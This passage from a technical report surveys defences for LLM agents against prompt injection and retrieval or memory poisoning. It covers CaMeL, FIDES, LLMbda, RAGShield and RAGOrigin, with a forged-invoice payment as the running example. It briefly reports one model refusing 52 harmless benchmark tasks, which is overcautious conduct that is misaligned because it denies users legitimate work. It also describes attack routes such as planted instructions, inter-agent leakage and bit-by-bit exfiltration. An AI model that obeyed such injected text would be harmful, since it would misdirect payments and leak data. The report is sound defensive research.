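Giving an agent the same access as its user is a weaker limit. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend giving it at most that much access, and less where possible. In their example of a booking assistant, this limit prevents a user from reading a colleague's calendar, but an instruction planted in a hotel description can still make the agent misuse anything the user has access to.

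The strict rule would make a simple assistant almost useless. To answer a supplier who asks when an invoice will be paid, the assistant needs both the supplier's email and the company's records. In 2023, Willison proposed a way around this called the dual LLM pattern, in which one model reads untrusted text and another acts.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues built on this pattern in 2025 with a system called CaMeL. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, separating the two models protects the plan, and CaMeL also tracks the data that flows through it. It works in four steps:

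1. Plan: a privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no outside data. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. Read: when the program needs a fact from an untrusted text, it calls a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a date.
3. Track: an interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It tags every value with its source and with who may read it, and a value calculated from others inherits their tags. The privileged model never reads the values.
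4. Check: before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with a security policy. For example, a policy might allow an email only if its recipient may read all the data in it.

If a clerk asks the assistant to pay Norvane's latest invoice, the program might look like this (our own simplified example):

> invoice = find_email("latest invoice from Norvane Castings")
>
> amount = reader("total due", invoice)
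>
> account = supplier_record("Norvane Castings").account
>
> pay(account, amount)

A hidden instruction in the invoice cannot add a line to this program, so it cannot make the assistant change a record or send an email. It can still make the reader return a wrong amount, and if the program contains alternatives, such as "if the invoice is overdue, pay today", the invoice can also affect which one runs.

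### Security gained and tasks lost

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on a version of the AgentDojo benchmark in which a coordinating agent divides each task among two to four specialised agents. They used CaMeL in every agent but set no security policies, so the results measure only the protection that fixed plans provide. They tested each model on 949 attack cases and 97 ordinary tasks, with one attempt per case.

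| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CaMeL | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

Fable 5 refused 52 of the harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the other 45 tasks, its completion rate fell from 91.1% to 84.4% with CaMeL.

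GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so on this test adding CaMeL reduced the share of tasks it completed by 13 percentage points with no measured gain in security. But the attack texts were fixed, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might work on GPT-5.5. A fixed plan also limits attacks that nobody has tried yet, a benefit that a benchmark score cannot measure.

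Most of the lost tasks failed because the planner had to finish the program before the agent had read anything. An ordinary agent can open a file, discover that it needs another and open that too, but a CaMeL agent can do this only if its planner anticipated it. The planner also needs an exact description of what each tool returns, which developers have to write in advance.

Security policies further reduce the number of ordinary tasks an agent completes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policies switched on. CaMeL blocked every attack, but the agent completed only 18 of 48 ordinary runs, about half as many as without the policies. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival system, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw.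 The smaller losses that Peters-Gill and colleagues measured for the newest models therefore don't include the effect of the checks that would protect an account number.

Zhao and colleagues object that CaMeL does not suit open-ended agents, which decide each step after seeing the result of the last. In one of the banking tasks, for example, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, but the planner cannot see those instructions. In Garby and colleagues' tests without policies, the planner wrote a program that could call whichever tool the file named. The attacker could then control the agent's actions again, and two attacks succeeded.

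### Gaps in the tracking and between agents

CaMeL can also fail when one protected agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three CaMeL agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction. The first two agents correctly treated it as data, but the coordinating agent then included the summary in its written request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions and planned an extra email, which sent the applicants' details to an outsider.

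Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each request between agents separate fields for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack succeeded in the same tests, but the completion rate fell further, from 73.2% to 66.0% for GPT-5.5 and from 38.1% to 24.7% for GPT-4.1.

Garby and colleagues found two leaks in CaMeL's tracking. The first occurs because the interpreter updates a variable's tags only on the branch of the program that runs. If a high bank balance causes the program to skip a change to a variable, the unchanged variable reveals something about the balance but has no tag to show it. The second occurs because CaMeL retries after a failure, and the tracking does not cover the retry loop. Each refusal by the policy can reveal one bit of a secret, so an attacker could extract the whole secret one bit at a time.

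Their solution is LLMbda, a small programming language in which every operation updates the tags. They proved its security properties with the proof checker Lean. An agent written in LLMbda completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with policies, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. Multi-CaMeL does not retry failed runs, but it can still leak information through skipped changes.

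### Tracking information without a fixed plan

FIDES, a system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft, tracks data but lets the agent choose its next step as it goes. Each piece of data has a label for who may read it and a label for who could have written it. When the agent combines two pieces, x and y, the labels combine as follows:

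> readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)
>
> writers(x and y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

A summary of a public web page and a confidential contract is as confidential as the contract and as untrustworthy as the page. Policies can set different rules for different parts of an action. For instance, a policy might require the recipient of a message to come from trusted data but allow the text to include material from the web.

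FIDES hides a tool result from the planning model only if reading it would make the model's input less trusted or more confidential. A quarantined model can then answer questions about the hidden text, but only in a restricted form. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, which leaves little room for an instruction, so a policy may allow it to influence an action. But that bit can still do harm if, for example, the question is whether Norvane has changed banks and a forged email leads the quarantined model to answer "yes".

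With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo. It completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same kind of enforcement when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used the reasoning model o1. Costa and colleagues chose not to track information that leaks through the agent's choice of actions, because blocking it would prevent too much ordinary work. The repeated planning can also use many tokens. For agents that operate a computer screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports a token overhead of 1.88 times the undefended agent's usage for a CaMeL design and 29.6 times for a FIDES design.

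*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) argues that tracking also has to follow data that a model has reworded, that influenced a decision, or that passed through memory into a later session. The paper's system detected such flows substantially better than FIDES in 400 test scenarios. It works offline, so it can help an investigator but doesn't block an action as it happens.

### Narrower designs, sandboxes and human approval

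Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while it depends on current language models. They propose six design patterns for agents with narrower jobs. In all six, untrusted text that an agent has read must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing through the results | Developers must foresee every action |
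| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading outside data | Change the content of a planned call, such as an email's text | The agent cannot add a step later |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Falsify the answer about the attacker's own document | The task must divide into separate documents |
| Dual LLM | One model acts, and another without tools reads | Falsify what the reader returns | The acting model works without seeing the content |
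| Code-then-execute | The plan is a program, as in CaMeL | Falsify values in the program | The planner must know data formats in advance |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the search made from the prompt | The reply may ignore details of the question |

"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" illustrates map-reduce with an agent that searches files for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. One model checks each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. At worst, a malicious file can get itself classified as an invoice, which the paper notes an attacker could also achieve with a fake invoice. The pattern keeps one bad document from affecting the others, but it does not verify that an invoice is genuine.

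A sandbox is an isolated environment that contains only the files, programs and network connections a task requires. For an agent that analyses data with Python code, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect that a sandbox would not make the agent less useful, although private data could still leak through its answers. Allowing a coding agent to use only trusted documentation and code is a significant restriction. A sandbox with a strict network allow-list should stop a backdoor that runs commands from downloading the attacker's script. A sandbox does little to protect an accounts assistant, because the payment tool has to be inside it.

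Human approval can stop almost any action, but only if the person notices that something is wrong. Frequent requests tire people, who then approve unsafe actions. Checking is also harder through some interfaces. For example, an email is easier to check on a desktop screen than through a voice assistant. Even a careful user can miss data that an attacker has hidden in invisible characters.

### The supplier payment, check by check

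In our running example, the clerk asks the assistant to pay Norvane's latest invoice. The genuine account ends in 4417, and the attacker wants the money to go to one ending in 9082. The result depends on how the attacker introduces the false number.

Suppose first that the email contains a hidden instruction to update Norvane's supplier record. CaMeL's program for this request has no step that changes a record, so the instruction has no effect. A reader without access to the records could not carry out the instruction either.

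Now suppose that the email contains no instruction, only a forged invoice with account 9082. If the program takes the account from the supplier record, as in the example above, the money goes to 4417. But the planner could just as reasonably have written:

> account = reader("account number", invoice)

The reader correctly returns 9082, because that is the number on the invoice, and the interpreter tags it as coming from an outside email. Without a policy, the interpreter makes the payment. The attacker has not changed the program, so the protection Peters-Gill and colleagues measured does not apply. A policy that accepts account numbers only from supplier records would stop the payment, but it would also block the first payment to every new supplier until someone had created a record.

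If the company's invoice software copied 9082 into the supplier record last month, the interpreter tags the number as internal data and the policy allows the payment, as SPILLWAY's target check would. The assistant's own notes cause the same problem if the memory system saves them without tags.

| Check | Hidden instruction to change the record | 9082 only on the invoice | 9082 in the supplier record |
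|---|---|---|---|
| Parameterised query, output encoding or eight-digit schema | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Sandbox that contains the record and payment tools | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Reader with no access to records or payments | Stopped | Passes if the payment uses the reader's answer | Passes |
| Plan fixed in advance, no policy | Stopped | Passes if the plan takes the number from the invoice | Passes |
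| Plan fixed in advance, with a policy that accounts must come from supplier records | Stopped | Stopped | Passes |
| Clerk approves each change and payment | Depends on the clerk | Depends on the clerk | Depends on the clerk |
| Clerk phones Norvane on a known number before any payment to a new account | Payment stopped | Payment stopped | Payment stopped |

The policy fails in the last column because it never compares the number with the truth. Its decision depends only on the action and the tags:

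> decision = policy(action, tags)

If account numbers 4417 and 9082 both arrive tagged "supplier record", the policy must treat them the same way. A stricter policy that blocked the payment to 9082 would therefore also block the genuine payment to 4417. An allow-list of account numbers could distinguish between them, but only if nobody had copied 9082 into that list too.

The two successful attacks on the agent by Garby and colleagues were of this kind. The user asked the agent to make a payment described in a text file, and the attacker replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. When the researchers prevented the agent from acting on any untrusted file, the attack failed, but so did the legitimate task. They report that CaMeL's creators had encountered the same case and excluded it from the attacks their system was meant to stop.

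The clerk's approval helps only if the screen shows the right information. "Norvane Castings, account ending 9082" looks normal to someone who doesn't remember the old number. A warning that the account differs from the one used for the last payment would give the clerk a reason to phone Norvane, using a number that did not come from the invoice or the altered record. Suppliers rarely change banks, so these calls would be rare.

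## Tracing data to its source and recovering from poisoning

A policy that accepts account numbers only from supplier records is no more reliable than those records. To find out how the attacker's number got into Norvane's record and undo the damage, the pump company needs provenance, which is a record of where each piece of data came from and who has changed it.

### What hashes, signatures and histories establish

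NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with partner agencies in four countries, recommends several kinds of record:

- A hash, H(d), shows whether file d has changed, but not who changed it. An attacker who can replace both the file and the stored hash can hide the change.
- A digital signature links the hash to a person or organisation. The supplier combines H(d) with a secret private key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key approved exactly this file.
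- A version history lists each change with its author and date. In an append-only ledger, each entry's hash also covers the previous hash, hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁). Altering an old entry changes every later hash, so anyone who kept a copy of a later one can detect the edit.
- An access log shows which account or program read or wrote the data, and when.

These records can show where data came from and whether it has been altered since, but not whether it is true. If the company's invoice software copies 9082 from a forged invoice into the supplier record and then signs it, the signature is valid and the history is complete, but the number is wrong. The NSA acknowledges the same limit for content credentials, which are signed details about a media file's origin and edits.

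After an attack, the company can still use the records to trace Norvane's record back to the forged invoice, then look for other records that the software changed because of emails from the same sender.

### RAGShield: signatures for a government knowledge base

*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) describes a defence for government assistants that answer questions about taxes and benefits. The first version, from April 2026, checks each document's hash and signature before adding it to the knowledge base. It also compares new documents with existing ones to find contradictions, unusual numbers and claims that no other document supports. It favours trusted sources during the search and keeps an audit trail.

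The main test used 500 passages and 200 questions from Natural Questions, with simulated signatures. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Attacker | No defence | Signature check only | Comparison with existing documents only | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with unsigned documents | 13.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Outsider with forged signatures | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Outsider using a trigger-based attack | 8.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
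| Insider with a valid signature | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider who knows the defence | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0% | 0% |

The signature check stopped every outsider but did not hinder insiders, who could sign their own false documents. The comparison stopped all five attacks without signatures, so this test cannot show how much signatures add. The attacks were also weak, since at most 13% succeeded with no defence. A simplified copy of RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each passage separately, let through at most 0.5%.

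Patil then tested an insider who edits existing documents. This attacker changed a single number in each of 20 documents, for example from 1788 to 1789, and succeeded on 17.5% of questions. The system compared only new documents with the rest and treated existing ones as trustworthy. The system also weakened when the knowledge base contained poison from the start. When 5% of the documents were poisoned, 5.7% of attacks succeeded, and when 10% were poisoned, 12.9% did.

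Storing a hash of every approved document would reveal such edits, as long as the insider cannot also approve the new hash. Patil also recommends regular checks against official sources and a new approval for every change. Most government documents do not yet have signatures to check.

A revised version of RAGShield extracts amounts and percentages, identifies what each one refers to, and compares it with the values in other sources. It checks the numbers directly because the vectors that retrieval systems use mostly represent a passage's topic. When Patil changed a tax deduction from $15,000 to $65,000, the similarity between the old and new vectors was 0.9998 out of 1.

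In a test on 2,742 passages from US tax publications, the defence blocked all 430 altered passages, including edits to existing documents. A filter that compared only vectors missed 81.6%. But when attackers tailored their text to this defence, 43 of 139 altered values got through, because it did not recognise forms such as "$15.5K" or numbers spelled out in words. The false-alarm test used 100 general passages with no government figures, so it gives little indication of how often the defence would block a genuine change.

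The method also needs an independent source, which for Norvane's account number could be the bank's record of past payments.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its passages

When a user reports a wrong answer, the operator has to find the passages responsible, possibly among millions. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced RAGForensics, a system for finding them. A feedback button sends the question and the wrong answer to the tracing software, which uses a language model to classify the retrieved passages as poisoned or not.

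Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, developed an alternative called RAGOrigin. It works in three steps:

1. It ranks the passages by similarity to the question and has the model answer from the first five, then the next five, and so on. It stops once half of the groups no longer produce the wrong answer, which usually leaves a few dozen passages to examine.
2. It scores each of these passages on its similarity to the question, on how well a second model can predict the question from it, and on how likely that model finds the wrong answer after reading it. It puts the three scores on a common scale and averages them.
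3. It divides the passages into two clusters by score and flags the higher-scoring cluster as poisoned.

The tests covered nine attacks on five collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages. Each attack planted five passages per question, and there were 100 successful attacks of each kind to trace. Before tracing, the attacks succeeded on 69% to 100% of questions.

| Tracing method and type of attack | Planted passages missed (two collections) | Attack success after deletion (five collections) |
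|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics, attacks that plant a chosen answer | 0–1% | 0–5% |
| RAGForensics, attacks that make the model refuse to answer | 54–87% | 55–97% |
| RAGOrigin, both types | Under 1% | 0–1% |

RAGForensics failed on the second type because instructions in the planted passages misled the model judging them. A tracing tool that relies on a language model's judgement is therefore open to the same kind of attack it is used to trace. RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of the clean passages it examined. Tracing one answer took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors and cost less than a tenth of a cent.

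These results assume that a user notices the error and reports it honestly, and that poisoning caused it. A user might not report a wrong account number until Norvane complains that nobody has paid it. The clustering step always produces two groups, so on its own it would also flag passages when the model had made an ordinary mistake. Zhang and colleagues deal separately with whether an error comes from poisoning.

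Deleting a whole passage can also remove good information, such as the delivery terms in a supplier record with one false number. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) therefore traces errors to the exact words. Its system hides suspicious pieces of text one at a time and repeats the question to see whether the wrong answer disappears. The paper reports the best overall balance between finding the poisoned words and not flagging too much text, in tests with five types of attack and six models. The operator must have saved the question, the answer and the exact passages the model read, because the knowledge base may have changed since.

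### Repairing documents and memory

To repair a knowledge base, the operator deletes the poisoned text and rebuilds the index, the stored set of vectors that the retriever searches. If the operator deletes only the original file, the retriever can still find the false text when its passages and vectors remain in the index. Because passages overlap, the same false sentence may appear in two of them. The operator must also block the source, or the next automatic import may bring the document back. The operator can then repeat the question to check the repair.

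Memory is harder to clean because the agent may have copied the false information into new notes. In the earlier example, the assistant read the forged email on 3 March and used its note on 2 April. Restoring a copy of the memory from 2 March would remove the false note and everything derived from it. It would also remove a month of genuine notes. An alternative is to delete only the notes that came from the email, directly or through other notes, but this works only if the memory system saved the source of each note.

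The studies described earlier measured how often planted memories take effect, but the field lacks comparable measurements of how completely an operator can remove them.

### Repairing a model's weights

Poisoned weights are the hardest to repair because no separate part of the model corresponds to one document. Training on a document changes many weights slightly. Every later update starts from the changed weights, so reversing the original update would not undo its influence on the later ones.

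The most reliable repair is to delete the poisoned documents and train the model again. The developer has to know which documents are poisoned and has to pay for the training twice. Restarting from a copy of the model made before the first poisoned document saves little, because if 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through the training data, the first appears on average after 0.4% of the training (our calculation, 1 ÷ 251). Poisoning in the post-training data is cheaper to undo, because the developer can go back to the pretrained model and repeat only the later stages.

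Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular examples without full retraining. One simple method reverses the direction of training on the poisoned documents P:

> θ ← θ + η∇L(P, θ)

Here η is the step size. The update makes the poisoned text less likely, but too few steps leave the behaviour in place, and too many damage the model's other abilities.

Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested several unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. The methods failed to remove the effects of several kinds of poisoning, even with a relatively large computing budget. Some had done well in other tests of unlearning, such as whether an observer can tell that a particular example was in the training data. A model can therefore pass such tests and still show the behaviour it learned from the poisoned data.

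Editing the weights directly did not remove the backdoor in Khilar's experiment. Developers can write training examples that contradict a payload only if they know what the payload is. NSA also recommends outnumbering poisoned examples with clean ones, but notes that this works only during training.

It is also hard to confirm that a repair has worked. An operator who has deleted a poisoned document can repeat the question that produced the bad answer, but a developer who does not know the trigger does not know which input to test.

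| Poisoned part | Repair | What the repair requires | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge base | Delete the text and rebuild the index | The poisoned passage, or a wrong answer to trace | Notes and actions based on the passage |
| Memory | Delete the note and its copies, or restore an earlier version | A source for each note, or a dated backup | Payments and other actions |
| Post-training data | Repeat post-training without the poison | The poisoned examples and the pretrained model | Any poison from pretraining |
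| Pretraining data | Train again from the start, or try unlearning | The poisoned documents and, for retraining, the full cost of training | Copies of the model that others have downloaded |

### Official guidance and law

ETSI, a European standards organisation, published TS 104 223, a technical specification on AI security, in April 2025. In December it adopted a successor, the European Standard EN 304 223, which uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. ETSI (2026) describes the new standard as reinforcing the principles of the old one.

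ETSI requires developers to document where their public training data came from, because they will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. It recommends recording at least the web address and the date of collection, so that developers can check whether a page reported as poisoned was in their training data. Developers must also publish hashes of the model components they share, and operators must log system and user actions. Operators must have a tested recovery plan, but ETSI only recommends the ability to restore a known good state. The standard defines data poisoning as an attack on training data. This excludes forged documents in a knowledge base, but the logging and recovery provisions still help against them.

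The requirements in ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) bind a company only if a contract or another rule makes them binding, and the Estonian standards catalogue lists no EU directive or regulation linked to the standard. The joint guidance from NSA and its partners is also voluntary. In its announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA, one of those partners, only encourages organisations to review the guidance. NIST's taxonomy of attacks is a voluntary reference that describes defences and their limits.

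Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding but does not apply yet. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks that manipulate training data or pretrained components. The article was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For AI systems built into regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028.

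Article 15 does not prescribe a particular method, such as hashes or signatures. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish technical standards. A company that follows them will be presumed to comply with the corresponding duties.

The table links the main provisions to the mechanisms described above.

| Provision | Mechanism | Evidence of effect |
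|---|---|---|
| Hashes for datasets or model components (NSA, ETSI) | Hash check | Detects changed files, but also rejects images that websites have harmlessly resized |
| Signed revisions and an append-only ledger (NSA) | Signatures and version history | In RAGShield's simulation, signatures stopped outsiders but not insiders |
| Source and date of public training data (ETSI) | Provenance record | ETSI reports no measurements |
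| Logs of system and user actions (ETSI) | Tracing | With RAGOrigin, attack success fell to 0–1% after deletion |
| Ability to restore a known good state (ETSI) | Backups and rollback | ETSI reports no measurements |
| Measures against data poisoning (Article 15) | Left to the provider and future standards | None yet, because the duty does not apply |

This evidence is about the mechanisms and comes mostly from small or simulated tests. It does not show how many companies follow the guidance or whether those that do suffer fewer attacks. ETSI has a separate specification for assessing whether a system meets its standard, and those assessments could eventually provide data on compliance.

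Even after December 2027, Article 15 would probably not cover the pump company's assistant, because the Act's list of stand-alone high-risk uses includes hiring and assessing people's creditworthiness, but not paying a company's suppliers. So if the company buys the assistant from another firm, it would have to ask for source records, logs and tested backups in the contract.
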